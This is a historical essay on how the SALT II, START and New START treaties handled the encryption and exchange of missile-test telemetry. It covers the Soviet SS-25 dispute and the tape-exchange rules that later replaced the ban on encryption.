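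Encrypting all telemetry is the clearest case of a violation, because the hidden channels must include the ones needed for verification. The tester could still argue that radar and other sensors provide enough information without telemetry. These sensors can often show that a missile is new, but they are much less useful for determining whether its throw-weight has grown by 4% or 6%.

### Naming the missing data

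To succeed with a complaint, the United States had to explain what the encryption had prevented it from checking. Gertz (1985), in *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts*, a Washington Times article based on a secret American report, described an exchange in the Standing Consultative Commission about a test of the SS-25, a new Soviet ICBM. The Americans asked why the Soviets had concealed data. The Soviet commissioner denied that they had, and asked what information the Americans could not pick up. The Americans refused to say, because the answer would have revealed the limits of their collection systems.

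The Soviets knew which channels they had encrypted, but not how many of the others the Americans could receive or what they could work out from them. If Washington had complained about the encryption of fuel-flow data, Soviet engineers could have inferred that American analysts had no other reliable way to calculate throw-weight. If it had complained about several channels but not fuel flow, they could have inferred that another method existed. Either inference would have helped them choose what to encrypt in the next test.

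Refusing to answer also caused problems. Nobody outside the American government could check an accusation that lacked details, and a Soviet official who sincerely wanted to comply would not have known which channels to open. The commission had done better with problems that the accused side could clear up by itself. In the mid-1970s, the Americans suspected that the Soviets were building forbidden missile silos. The Soviets supplied information showing that the structures did not contain missiles (Miller 1985, *Salt Shakers*), and the Americans did not need to explain what their satellites could detect.

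Fear of disclosure also helped make the clause vague. The Washington Post reported that for several years American negotiators had orders not to mention telemetry, even while they pressed for limits on concealment. The two sides began discussing it only when a Soviet negotiator used the word. Miller, who taught defence studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also blamed secrecy for the vague wording, and said both superpowers had wanted to keep the right to encrypt.

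The negotiators could have reduced the problem by listing the protected measurements in the treaty. Rocket engineers know which readings determine throw-weight, so a list based on physics would have revealed fairly little about American listening posts. But the Soviets had already rejected a similar idea in October 1978.

### The argument over ratification

Edward Rowny, the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks, complained of a slightly different flaw, which he called a "Catch 22". In his memoirs for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, he explained that the Soviets had promised not to encrypt data covered by the treaty's provisions, then refused to include what the Americans wanted those provisions to cover. The Soviets could therefore keep data outside the promise by rejecting any provision that would cover it. Rowny called the result "a meaningless exercise".

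Rowny was right that the treaty did not restrict accuracy, but it did limit launch-weight, throw-weight and the number of warheads, so the promise still mattered. He may also have misremembered the American position. He recalled the delegation demanding "No encryption, period", but The Washington Post reported that the United States never proposed a complete ban, mainly because its negotiators thought the Soviets would reject one. The White House had planned a ban in 1977, and Rowny may have remembered that plan as an offer.

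Gordon Humphrey, a Republican senator, thought the treaty would have been hard to enforce even with readable telemetry. Humphrey (1980) pointed out in *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* that the SS-19 first flew in early 1973, but American intelligence needed until early 1975 to estimate its size and throw-weight confidently enough to question the Soviets about it. He also cited reports that American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet ICBMs were uncertain by about 10%, and asked how anyone could verify a 5% change from such a baseline.

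His arithmetic needs correcting because the 5% rule applied to length and diameter separately, not to volume. A missile that grew by 5% in each would gain nearly 16% in volume, which his analysts could notice. The argument works better for throw-weight, since a 5% error in thrust can throw off the estimate by nearly 7%. It also slightly weakens the complaint about encryption, because if analysts could not reliably measure a 5% change from unencrypted signals, part of the problem was the precision of the limit.

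The administration defended a less demanding standard. Malcolm Toon, the ambassador in Moscow, had declined to endorse the treaty at the Vienna summit, partly because the United States had lost its listening posts in Iran. After intelligence briefings in Washington, he testified on 25 July 1979 that no militarily significant violation, meaning one that could affect the strategic balance, could escape detection (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The SALT II Treaty*, 1979). This doesn't contradict Humphrey, because a missile with 8% too much throw-weight would break the treaty but hardly change the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads each.

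Some opponents of the treaty agreed with the administration that it was adequately verifiable. Senator Barry Goldwater reached that conclusion after reviewing a 14-volume Senate study of verification, but still intended to vote against the treaty, according to Aviation Week & Space Technology's *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*.

Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University made the fullest case for Toon's standard in a paper for the Mershon Center's simulated Senate hearing, *SALT II* (1979). They argued that arms control needs less information than military intelligence does, because only data connected with a treaty limit are relevant. They also thought the United States did not need courtroom proof, since it had no judge to persuade. It could act on a reasonable suspicion by demanding an explanation or threatening to respond in kind, and an evasive Soviet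 answer would itself be informative.

This is a serious reply to the problem of naming the missing data, but it helps only a government that is content to act on its own judgement and doesn't need evidence to convince its allies, its legislature or the accused state.

Milburn and Watman also calculated how likely the Soviets were to keep a weapon secret through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. The calculation assumes that the four chances are independent, which is doubtful, because a government that hides one stage well will probably hide the others well too. It also doesn't address the problem with encryption, because the Americans easily discovered that the SS-25 existed but had trouble measuring it.

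The Senate never voted on the treaty. Rowny put its support at about 55 senators, well short of the required two-thirds. Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979.

### What the Soviet Union still owed

SALT II had legal force for a time even though it was never ratified, according to the Reagan administration's first public report on compliance (Reagan Library, 1984). A state that has signed a treaty and may still ratify it must not take actions that would "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty. The administration held that both countries were under this duty until 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify. After that, each had only a political commitment. Washington promised not to undercut SALT II as long as Moscow did the same, and the Soviets said they would also abide by its provisions.

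The legal charge therefore covered a short period, and it was harder to prove than an ordinary breach, because a state can break one clause of a treaty without defeating its purpose. The administration could argue that verification was essential to SALT II, so hiding tests defeated the whole agreement. But most of the encryption that alarmed the administration came after 1981, when the Soviet Union was bound only by a promise and not by a legal obligation.

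The dates also differed between documents. The 1984 report treated the political commitment as applying from 1981. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, a secret directive from February 1985, found that the Soviet Union had violated a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment since 1982, which, read literally, leaves out 1981.

### Heavier encryption

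The Washington Post reported that the Soviets sharply increased their encryption around 1981. Earle's explanation, which he called a "subjective view", was that they encrypted more once the United States had made it clear that it would not ratify the treaty. The timing fits his explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the Soviets were about to test a new generation of missiles and had more to hide.

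The disputed tests involved three missiles. The SS-N-20 was an SLBM for the Typhoon submarine. The SS-24 was an ICBM with several warheads. The Soviets began testing it in 1982 and declared it their one permitted new type. In early 1983 they began testing the SS-25, a mobile ICBM with a single warhead.

Critics of Soviet conduct published figures for how much telemetry was encrypted. Humphrey cited aerospace industry reports that the Soviets had encoded over 70% of the telemetry from a Typhoon missile test in January 1980. If that is right, it is one of the few published examples from the period when the legal duty applied. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984), a memorandum from a conservative research institute, claimed more than 90% for the SS-25, and a list of alleged violations in the Congressional Record gave 95 to 100% for several missiles. These publications argued for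 a tougher American policy, and their figures are evidence of what critics believed and wanted others to believe. They do not make clear whether the percentages refer to channels, flight time or something else.

The percentage of channels encrypted would not by itself show whether the Soviet Union broke the rule. Encrypting 60% of them might be legal if the other 40% included every reading needed to check the limits, and encrypting a single channel might be illegal if it carried one of those readings. Still, if the highest figures were even roughly correct, the unencrypted channels seem unlikely to have included all the needed readings.

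The Heritage memorandum also repeated press reports that the Soviets were jamming the American satellites that monitored missile tests. Jamming would have plainly breached the ban on interference, regardless of which data mattered. But none of the nineteen judgements in the White House's February 1985 directive was a finding of jamming, although the directive ordered an urgent study of the denial of data needed for monitoring.

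The secret report that Gertz described stated that the United States normally had no other source of data on the SS-24, SS-25 and SS-N-20, and that Washington had to assume the Soviets knew this. If so, encryption had clearly impeded verification, and the Soviets could not plausibly call the effect accidental. But somebody in Washington leaked the report, which revealed to the Soviets something the American commissioner would not tell them in Geneva.

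### Charges and replies

The 1984 report, published on 23 January, called Soviet encryption a violation, without the qualifications it attached to several other charges. It described the extent of encryption on new missiles as "deliberate impeding of verification" and cited the SS-25 as an example. It listed no channels and gave no percentages. Reagan's next message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1985) reaffirmed the finding, as did the secret directives of February and December 1985.

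The December directive, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), also charged that the Soviets had concealed the association between the SS-25 missile and its launcher during tests. A note to Article XV expressly forbade such concealment.

The Soviets maintained, in public and through diplomatic channels, that their encryption stayed within what SALT II allowed. In December 1985 they still claimed to be complying fully with all their arms control commitments. According to Gertz, the Soviet commissioner denied in the commission that anything was wrong with the SS-25 test, then added that the two sides had "no strict obligations" to follow a treaty that was never ratified.

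The commission might have worked out a practical standard, but neither government was using it well. Miller wrote that the Soviets refused to discuss compliance with SALT II there because the Americans would not ratify it. That must be a little too strong, since the Soviets did respond about the SS-25, though only with a denial and a request for American secrets. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the commission between 1981 and 1985, and that accusations in the press made useful talks harder. The Americans did keep raising the subject. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document*, prepared for the commission's 29th session, still includes telemetry encryption among its topics.

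### Was the SS-25 a second new type?

SALT II allowed the Soviets one new type of ICBM, and they had used that allowance on the SS-24. They described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. To qualify, the SS-25 had to have the same number of stages and kinds of propellant as the SS-13 and stay within 5% of it on all four measurements.

The Americans became surer of their case. In January 1984 they called the SS-25 a "probable" violation and admitted that the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous". A year later they cited two years of Soviet tests and dropped the word "probable". In December 1985 they added that deploying the missile was a further violation.

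Throw-weight was the main issue. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that the SS-25 had 50% more throw-weight than the SS-13, according to The Washington Post. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the older missile and overestimated the newer one. His reply had some basis, since the United States had less solid intelligence on the SS-13, as Miller noted, citing the Arms Control Association, a private group that supported SALT.

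But the American errors would have had to be large for the true difference to be only 5%. If the estimated throw-weight of the SS-13 is 100 units, that of the SS-25 is 150. If the Americans had been 10% too low on the SS-13 and 10% too high on the SS-25, the corrected figures would be roughly 110 and 135, and the newer missile's throw-weight would still be about 23% greater. For a 5% difference, the true figures might be 120 and 126, which are 20% above the American estimate for the SS-13 and 16% below the one for the SS-25.

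The disagreement may also have been about what to count. Under SALT II, whether some of the devices for releasing or aiming warheads counted towards throw-weight depended on how much speed they could add. Two analysts could in good faith get different totals for the same missile if they disagreed about whether to include a device. The Post reported that Akhromeyev relied on "technicalities" that the Americans rejected, but it did not say what they were.

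The United States argued that the SS-25 was an illegal new type of missile, and that it would have broken the treaty even as an existing type. A single warhead on an existing type had to weigh at least half the missile's throw-weight. This rule was meant to stop a country from testing a missile with one small warhead and plenty of unused capacity, and then quickly adding more warheads. The administration found that the SS-25's warhead was too light.

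This argument was clever, but it rested on what the 1984 report called "the one test for which data are available". Anyone in the Soviet missile programme who read that phrase could probably guess which test it was. The worry behind the rule was still reasonable. By early 1987, American intelligence expected the Soviets to test a version of the SS-25 that could carry several warheads, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

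### How strong was the charge?

The United States maintained that encryption had hidden data it needed to verify the limit on new types, but also that it had convincing evidence that the SS-25 violated that limit. Both claims can be true, because encryption can impede verification without preventing it, and needing two years of testing to reach a conclusion is a real impediment. But each claim weakens the other, since the more the United States knew about the SS-25, the less encryption could have hindered verification.

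Miller saw the SS-25 charge as a dispute about facts, because the treaty was clear but the evidence was uncertain. He had little doubt that the Soviets had greatly increased encryption since 1981, but he thought the standard for judging it was so vague that a clash was probably inevitable. He added that the Soviets could correct the encryption problem by encoding less in their next test, whereas nobody could undo the testing of a forbidden missile.

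Opinion was divided even inside the American government. *Arms experts fault report* (1985), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, quoted an American official who called the December 1985 report a "political document" that lacked balance. Reagan administration officials also conceded to The Washington Post that deciding when encryption impedes verification is a "judgment call". An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1986) claimed that most arms control experts challenged Reagan's conclusions, but the article was accusing the administration of manipulating the public and did not prove its claim about the experts.

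Soviet encryption probably violated the clause as written. The Soviets encrypted heavily on new missiles whose weights the treaty limited, and continued even though they knew the Americans objected. It is doubtful how far the clause still bound them. There is little public evidence from the years when they had a legal duty to comply, and in later years they were breaking only a promise to observe a treaty that the United States had declined to ratify. The charge about the SS-25 was also plausible, since the missile could have been legal only if American analysts were badly wrong. But the supporting data remained secret, so outsiders had to take the 50% figure largely on trust.

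### The end of SALT II

In June 1985 Reagan said the United States would continue to observe SALT II at least until the end of the year. He called the SS-25 a violation the Soviets could not correct, and claimed the right to respond by building another new ICBM. In December his administration extended the policy past the date the treaty would have expired, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*.

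President Reagan changed course on 27 May 1986, announcing that the United States would no longer base decisions about its strategic forces on the SALT limits. In a later account published by the State Department, he gave the pattern of Soviet noncompliance as the primary reason, and noted that the treaty was unratified and would have expired by then. The treaty commission held a special session in July at the Soviet Union's request. The United States promised not to deploy more strategic delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union, provided the threat did not change significantly. It also invited the Soviet Union to join a policy of mutual restraint, but the Soviet Union declined.

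On 28 November 1986 the United States deployed its 131st bomber equipped with cruise missiles, putting the country over SALT II's combined limit of 1,320 for these bombers and multiple-warhead missiles. Exceeding the limit did not recover the hidden telemetry, and three months later Reagan's directive reported that Soviet encryption was still hampering American monitoring.

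## How did START replace a ban on denial with an exchange of data?

START required each country to broadcast the telemetry from nearly every missile test in readable form and give the other side recordings of it. SALT II had allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, so a country that complained had to explain which data were missing and why they mattered. Under Article X of START, the testing country had to provide the data whether or not the other side could show a need for them, so a government could complain about an encrypted signal or a late tape without revealing what its own antennas had picked up.

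Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 31 July 1991, and it entered into force on 5 December 1994, according to the State Department's *Preface* to its records of the talks. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had replaced it as parties.

### What the treaty had to count

START limited two totals that satellites could not photograph. These were the number of warheads on each side's missiles and bombers, capped at 6,000, and the combined throw-weight of each side's missiles. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1990) records that in December 1990 the Americans offered to cap throw-weight at 54% of the Soviet total at the time of signature. The final treaty set the cap at 3,600 metric tons. A small error about one type of missile is multiplied by the number deployed.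 If an analyst overestimated a missile's throw-weight by 200 kg and 300 of that type were deployed, the total would be 60 metric tons too high.

Every deployed missile of a given type was counted as carrying the same number of warheads. For future missiles, the American offer set this number at the most re-entry vehicles (the shells that carry warheads down through the atmosphere) released in any test. Simulated releases also counted. In these, the dispensing mechanism performs the steps for releasing a warhead but doesn't release one, so radar has no extra object to track, but the telemetry can show the command and the manoeuvre.

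The offer also included a minimum, which the final treaty kept. The number could not be lower than 40% of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. Take a missile with a throw-weight of 3,000 kg and a lightest re-entry vehicle of 180 kg:

- 40% of 3,000 kg = 1,200 kg
- 1,200 kg ÷ 180 kg = 6.67, rounded down to 6

A country that tested this missile with only four warheads would still have had to count it as carrying six. To check that count, the other side needed to know the throw-weight and how many releases had taken place.

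Telemetry mattered less for deciding whether a missile was a new type, because Washington had learned from the argument over the SS-25. In December 1990 the Soviets proposed reusing SALT II's 5% thresholds. The Americans refused to include throw-weight, saying it would lead to "ambiguities and compliance concerns similar to those in SALT II". But Edward Rowny, in his memoirs for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, remembered that it was the Soviets who refused to take throw-weight into account, in 1991. The two sides may have swapped positions over the winter. They eventually included throw-weight, but with a looser threshold of 21%.

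### The talks on "data denial"

The Reagan administration did not want to keep SALT II's limit on encryption. One of its studies, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, found the treaty's main limits, including that one, unsuitable even for a temporary policy of restraint. The study described them as obsolete and permissive, and said Soviet violations had made them largely irrelevant.

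According to the State Department, the two governments made START part of the wider Nuclear and Space Talks in March 1985. They showed signs of progress on telemetry in September 1989, when Secretary of State James Baker hosted the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in Wyoming. A document at the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, records a later conversation between the two governments in which one speaker listed telemetry encryption among the subjects on which they had made progress.

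Telemetry took up a good deal of time in the talks. In Moscow on 9 February 1990, Robert Gates, then Bush's deputy national security adviser, took notes on paper printed with a drawing of the Soviet Foreign Ministry. Next to the drawing he wrote "Church of the Immaculate Reception Our Lady of Telemetry", according to the State Department's *Chapter 4, February–April 1990*.

By then American officials were working on a separate "Data Denial Agreement". The draft would have let a country encrypt tests of some missiles used as research boosters, and of any type it had fully retired. Some American officials worried that the Soviets might put the upper stages of an active missile on an exempt first stage and develop improvements in secret, so they suggested extending the agreement to every stage of a missile.

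The strongest objection came from the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran America's spy satellites. In *Data Denial Agreement Implications* (1990), its director, Martin Faga, warned that the change might affect START's inspection rules. The United States wanted inspectors at suspect sites to be able to search only for first stages. Upper stages are much smaller, so adding them would have let inspectors look into smaller spaces, including some that held American satellite equipment. Faga thought it might be better to leave the loophole open. The office also asked for an exemption for space-launch payloads, at least once they had separated from the final boost stage.

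His agency still wanted Soviet telemetry badly, and its main concern later that year was the power of the missiles' transmissions. The negotiators were considering a rule that telemetry transmitters must use at least one watt. Faga argued in the National Reconnaissance Office's *DNRO-DCI Memo Re "Current Practices"* (1990) that the two sides should instead promise to keep their current practices, including power levels and other signal characteristics. He mentioned collection capabilities, future costs and the risk of trouble in the Senate. Censors removed the technical details, but lower power would make the signals harder to collect. If a missile that used to transmit at ten watts transmits at one, the signal reaching a satellite is ten times weaker, and a dish would need to be about three times as wide to collect the same power.

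Faga also asked for an exchange of telemetry data "to guard against future changes in the collection environment". *Telemetry Parameter Definitions for START* (1990), another memorandum from his agency, the National Reconnaissance Office, described what the United States could collect from Soviet tests as "adequate but not robust". The satellite agency thus saw the exchange partly as insurance, since the United States would still receive the tapes if interception became harder.

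By December the rest of the American government agreed. Brent Scowcroft's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* recorded the consensus at a meeting on 6 December 1990 that each side would provide a tape of all the telemetry it transmitted, enough information to turn the recorded signals into physical values, and a record of the missile's acceleration.

American officials wanted two exemptions. One would let them withhold the explanations needed to read measurements made inside a re-entry vehicle. Scowcroft asked the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies to study how this could work. The other would let them delete data when a test revealed an embarrassing fault. Their paper limited this right to data about "serious, unanticipated problems" and the measures taken to fix them, for a small number of flights each year. A country could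 never use it to withhold data needed to monitor acceleration, stage separation, or the commands and releases that separated the re-entry vehicles.

Baker gave Shevardnadze a version of this plan during their meetings from 7 to 12 December. Each side would have kept its broadcasting practices of 1 December 1990 for five years, though the Americans said they could accept three. If the two sides had not agreed on permanent rules by the end of that period, either could copy the other's practices, which gave each a reason to broadcast generously.

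The Soviets did not accept at once. Rowny lists their refusal to exchange telemetry among the major issues still open in 1991, and complains that Bush misled people by calling such issues merely technical. In July, before an economic summit in London, Bush asked Gorbachev to send someone to Washington with the power to settle them. The negotiators finished on 29 July, two days before the signing.

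### Why Moscow accepted

American documents from the talks record Soviet positions much better than Soviet motives, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

By the time of START, the Soviet Union had already abandoned the principle Brezhnev defended in Vienna, that each side should verify with its own means. It had admitted American inspectors under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of shorter-range missiles. START added twelve kinds of inspection and more than 80 kinds of notification, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*. After agreeing to let American monitors watch a missile factory around the clock, Moscow could hardly object on principle to handing over telemetry tapes.

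The Soviets also got better terms than the total ban the White House had planned in 1977. They could still protect most of the data from their warheads and did not have to explain every measurement they broadcast. The exchange was also mutual, though this was probably worth less to them, since Soviet ships could already listen to American tests. The Soviet economy was in steep decline, and Bush had told his negotiators to reach an agreement quickly. Gorbachev presumably wanted a treaty more than he wanted to keep the remaining telemetry secret. I would not put much weight on any one of these reasons, but the first two at least explain why a deal was easier for the Soviets to accept than it had been in 1978.

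### One test, from notice to tapes

Suppose Russia tests an SS-25 while the treaty is in force. Under a separate 1988 agreement, it announces the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours ahead. If it will record the telemetry on a new kind of tape or machine, it must demonstrate the new equipment to the Americans at least 30 days before the test. If only the recording format has changed, it only has to send a written description 60 days ahead.

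START does not require anyone to make any particular measurement during a missile test, according to an American explanation of the rules, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*. But a country that tests a missile without accelerometers must still give the other side an acceleration record, based on tracking data or, failing that, on engineering estimates.

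During the flight, the missile broadcasts everything it measures. Article X forbids any activity that denies full access to the telemetry, including encryption, jamming, narrow beams and encapsulation. It also forbids sending data about the stages or the dispensing mechanism from a re-entry vehicle. The rules for re-entry vehicles are looser, so a party might otherwise have been tempted to send the data that way.

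The Russians then have to deliver a package through diplomatic channels. The original deadline was 50 days after the flight, and the parties later extended it to 65, as the State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002) shows. The package has four parts:

- tapes of all the telemetry broadcast during the flight, and of any encapsulated data the Russians recovered
- a summary of each tape, which must identify any gaps or poor stretches and explain them where possible
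- interpretive data, which describe the format and contents of the recording
- an acceleration profile

The tapes can be copies. If several ground stations recorded the same signal, the Russians may merge the recordings, provided nothing is lost.

Interpretive data come in two layers. Telemetry arrives as a stream of bits grouped into words, which are grouped into repeating frames. With ten bits to a word, 100 words to a frame and 50 frames a second, for example, the receiver gets 50,000 bits every second with no obvious place to start reading. The first layer gives the length of the words and frames, the pattern that marks the start of a frame, and the position of each measurement within it. It covers all telemetry except data broadcast from a re-entry vehicle.

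The second layer gives the names of measurements and the formulas for converting them into physical values. It covers only the readings needed to determine the acceleration of the stages and dispensing mechanism, the times they separate, and the times of the commands and releases for the re-entry vehicles. SALT II did not include such a list.

An American analyst can therefore extract a clean series of numbers from an SS-25 tape, but the Russians need not say that the numbers measure fuel flow. This limits the collateral information in the exchange, though the analyst might still identify the measurement from the shape of the curve, as Brandwein's colleagues did with much noisier signals.

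The acceleration profile must be accurate to better than 0.1 metres per second squared, with at least five readings a second in three dimensions. If a missile accelerates at 50 metres per second squared just before its engine stops, an error of 0.1 changes the estimated mass by 0.2%, or about 8 kg for a mass of 4,000 kg. Uncertainty about thrust and the weight of the empty stage causes larger errors. If the tester cannot measure acceleration this precisely, it provides the best profile it can.

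The State Department's *Provision of Tapes and Data Associated with the Analysis of Telemetric Information* requires the profile to run for at least ten seconds after the last re-entry vehicle has been dispensed, unless the mechanism stops responding to control signals first. Without such a rule, a tester could have ended the record just before an extra release.

If a tape was incomplete or too poor in quality to process, the Americans could complain within 45 days of receiving it. The Russians then had 30 days, later extended to 45, to send an explanation or a new copy. If that did not settle the matter, either side could take it to START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission.

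An official complaining about a START tape could show the tape as evidence, whereas the Americans in the SS-25 dispute had no such evidence they could show. But if the Americans had intercepted a signal that was missing from the tapes, they could still prove it only by revealing the interception. The duty to broadcast still mattered after the exchange of tapes began, partly because each side could privately compare the tapes it received with the signals it had intercepted. A tester who doctored a tape could not be sure how much the other side already knew.

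### The exceptions

The negotiators dropped the proposed right to delete embarrassing faults, but they kept several exceptions for warhead data and older missiles.

| Method | Which tests | What the tester may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Former and retired types of missile, plus at most two tests a year of one existing type | Data about the front section, and only after it has separated from the rest of the missile |
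| Encapsulation | Any type | Measurements in a re-entry vehicle while hot, electrically charged gas surrounds it |
| Encapsulation | Minuteman II, an American ICBM | Measurements in a re-entry vehicle throughout the flight |

Article X capped the use of these methods at eleven flight tests a year for each side. A country had to name the existing missile type it would exempt at least 30 days before first using the exemption, and it could not switch to another active type until it retired that one. It could never encrypt data on how the stages or dispensing mechanism worked, so the readings for throw-weight and warhead releases stayed unencrypted even in an exempt test.

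The exception for hot gas deprived the other side of very little data. Radio signals cannot get through the gas, so a missile could not have broadcast those measurements anyway. When possible, the tester had to broadcast the readings from before and after the gas blocked the signal, and then repeat some of those recorded while it was blocked. A listener could check that the tape was genuine by comparing it with the broadcast. The Minuteman II exception existed because the missile's re-entry vehicles already recorded their data on board, and the Americans did not want to pay to redesign an old system.

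### Making the tapes usable

Each side chose its own recording method, so an American analyst needed the right machine to play a Soviet tape. The treaty therefore required both sides to demonstrate their tapes and playback equipment within 120 days of signature, by 28 November 1991. Each had also said that on that date it would voluntarily stop encrypting and jamming its tests.

The demonstrations were probably late, because the two commissioners agreed on the procedure only on 26 November. Their letters, in the State Department's *Telemetric Playback Demonstration* (1991), allowed each side to send up to 17 observers. The hosts had to play every type of tape they planned to provide, with data representing a flight from launch to impact or a whole period of encapsulation. They also had to answer questions about playback and let the visitors take the tapes home. Each side could therefore test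 whether it could read the other's recordings three years before the treaty required them to exchange any.

The two countries then supplied each other with playback equipment, which the State Department lists in *Provision and Installation of Equipment Necessary for and Equipment Related to Playback*. Russia provided tape recorders, a demodulator and connecting cables. The United States provided a tape recorder and a time-code reader, then added a telemetry receiver and other equipment "as a matter of goodwill". After a demonstration in Washington in August 1992, the United States also agreed to send a Panasonic video recorder and a colour monitor.

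The supplier paid for the equipment and its installation, and had to make sure it worked. The recipient paid for later training, maintenance and spare parts, which the supplier had to provide on request. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information* includes these rules, and also covers visas, meals and a limit of 14 people on each training or maintenance team. These details mattered because a broken tape recorder could have stopped the exchange as effectively as encryption.

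The recipient could not pass the equipment or its manuals to other countries. Under Annex 3 to the protocol (the State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*), only the country that conducted a test could publish the data from it, unless the parties agreed otherwise. But officials could share the data with colleagues who needed it for work on the treaty.

Annex 3 kept Russian telemetry away from newspapers and from third countries, which might have learned something about building missiles. It did much less to protect Russia from the United States, because no inspector could check whether American analysts used a tape only to verify the treaty. A tester was protected from the other party mainly by what it could leave unexplained.

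### The exchange in practice

The parties kept adjusting the arrangements through the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. At least nine of the commission's 55 numbered agreements, as listed by the Defense Department, dealt with telemetry. The commission settled the rules for copied tapes and acceleration profiles in April 1993, before the treaty was in force. Later agreements extended the deadlines, changed the summaries for encrypted tapes, and arranged the transfer of new playback equipment.

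These changes are fairly good evidence that the two sides were routinely exchanging tapes, since governments have little reason to negotiate an extra 15 days for answering complaints about tapes unless such complaints sometimes arise.

The agreements do not show how many tapes the two sides exchanged, how many were defective, or how often either side used its exemptions. They also do not show whether the tapes improved American estimates of throw-weight, and outside experts could not test this because neither side was allowed to publish the other's data. The legal duty to exchange telemetry after every flight test lasted fifteen years, until START expired in December 2009.

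## Why did New START keep only a small part of the exchange, and what happened to it?

New START dropped START's requirement to exchange telemetry after every flight test. Instead, the two sides agreed each year how many launches to cover, up to five, and they kept choosing one. Russia stopped taking part in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The full exchange under START had been useful. In October 2010 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that 15 years of START tapes had provided "extraordinary insight into Russian missile design and characteristics". It acknowledged persistent disputes over the telemetry rules, but said the two sides had rarely used their exemptions. The committee was recommending that the Senate approve New START, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of the full exchange, which the new treaty gave up.

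### The 2010 terms

Article IX of New START had the two sides exchange telemetry by mutual agreement and "on a parity basis", so both had to cover the same number of launches. Early each year, the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission had to agree on how many of the previous year's launches to cover. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) confirms that the number could not exceed five. Each side then chose which of its own launches to hand over data on.

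Under the treaty's telemetry annex, published by the Defense Department, if Russia thought it might offer the recording of a launch in January 2014, for example, its launch notification had to list the radio frequencies, to the nearest tenth of a megahertz, and the method of modulation. It could not encrypt the telemetry it might hand over or otherwise deny access to the signal. If it did not intend to offer the recording, it could deny access to the telemetry by any method.

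On 20 February 2015 the commission agreed that each side would share telemetry from one 2014 launch. The two governments then had 60 days to deliver their packages, and had to do so simultaneously so neither went first. The Americans might therefore have waited about 15 months, until late April 2015, for a recording of the January 2014 flight. Under START, they would have received it within 65 days.

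The package contained the recording, a summary of it and interpretive data, which had to give each measurement's designation and the recording's format. Each package had to be complete, without references to data from earlier launches. The annex did not require an acceleration profile. It required a description of any conversion that the missile's own equipment applied to a reading, but did not expressly require the formulas for converting the broadcast numbers back into physical values. START had required those formulas for acceleration.

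The annex excluded all telemetry from re-entry vehicles and from anything else the missile was meant to deliver into the upper atmosphere or space. An agreement signed by the Bilateral Consultative Commission (2012) then required the recording to run from first-stage ignition until the missile issued the command to separate the dispensing mechanism, or the first other payload object, from the final stage. If the missile went out of control before then, the recording could end one second after control was lost.

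The recording therefore included the key reading for throw-weight, the acceleration just before the last engine cut off. It did not cover the release of the warheads, which happens after the dispensing mechanism separates.

New START also defined telemetry more narrowly, as only what the missile broadcast, so the exchange no longer included encapsulated data, which START had covered. A country using the "tape bucket" that had alarmed American officials in 1979 would not have had to share the data recorded on it.

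| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Launches covered | Every flight test of an ICBM or SLBM | An equal number for each side, at most five a year |
| Who chose them | Nobody, since all counted | The side that conducted the tests |
| Encryption and other denial | Banned, with limited exceptions | Allowed on any launch the tester did not intend to offer |
| Part of the flight | All telemetry broadcast during the flight | From first-stage ignition to the command separating the dispensing mechanism or first payload object |
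| Data from re-entry vehicles | Included, with exceptions | Excluded |
| Measurements recorded on board | Included if recovered | Outside the definition |
| Acceleration profile | Required | Not required |
| Delivery | Within 65 days of the flight | Within 60 days of the commission's decision the next year |
| Cost of playback equipment | Paid by the supplier | Paid by the recipient |

### Limits that did not need telemetry

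The American government's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation explained the change on 8 April 2010, the day the two presidents signed the treaty. It stated that verifying New START did not require telemetry, because none of the treaty's limits depended on it. For example, New START let each side develop new types of missile freely, so neither needed to measure the launch-weight or throw-weight of the other's missiles to tell a new type from an old one. New START also dropped START's cap on total throw-weight.

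New START still limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, but it counted them differently. Suppose Russia had 100 missiles of a type that had released six warheads in a test, and loaded each with four. Those missiles would have counted as 600 warheads under START, but as 400, the number actually loaded, under New START. Telemetry from the test could show that the missile had room for six warheads, but not that Russia had loaded only four.

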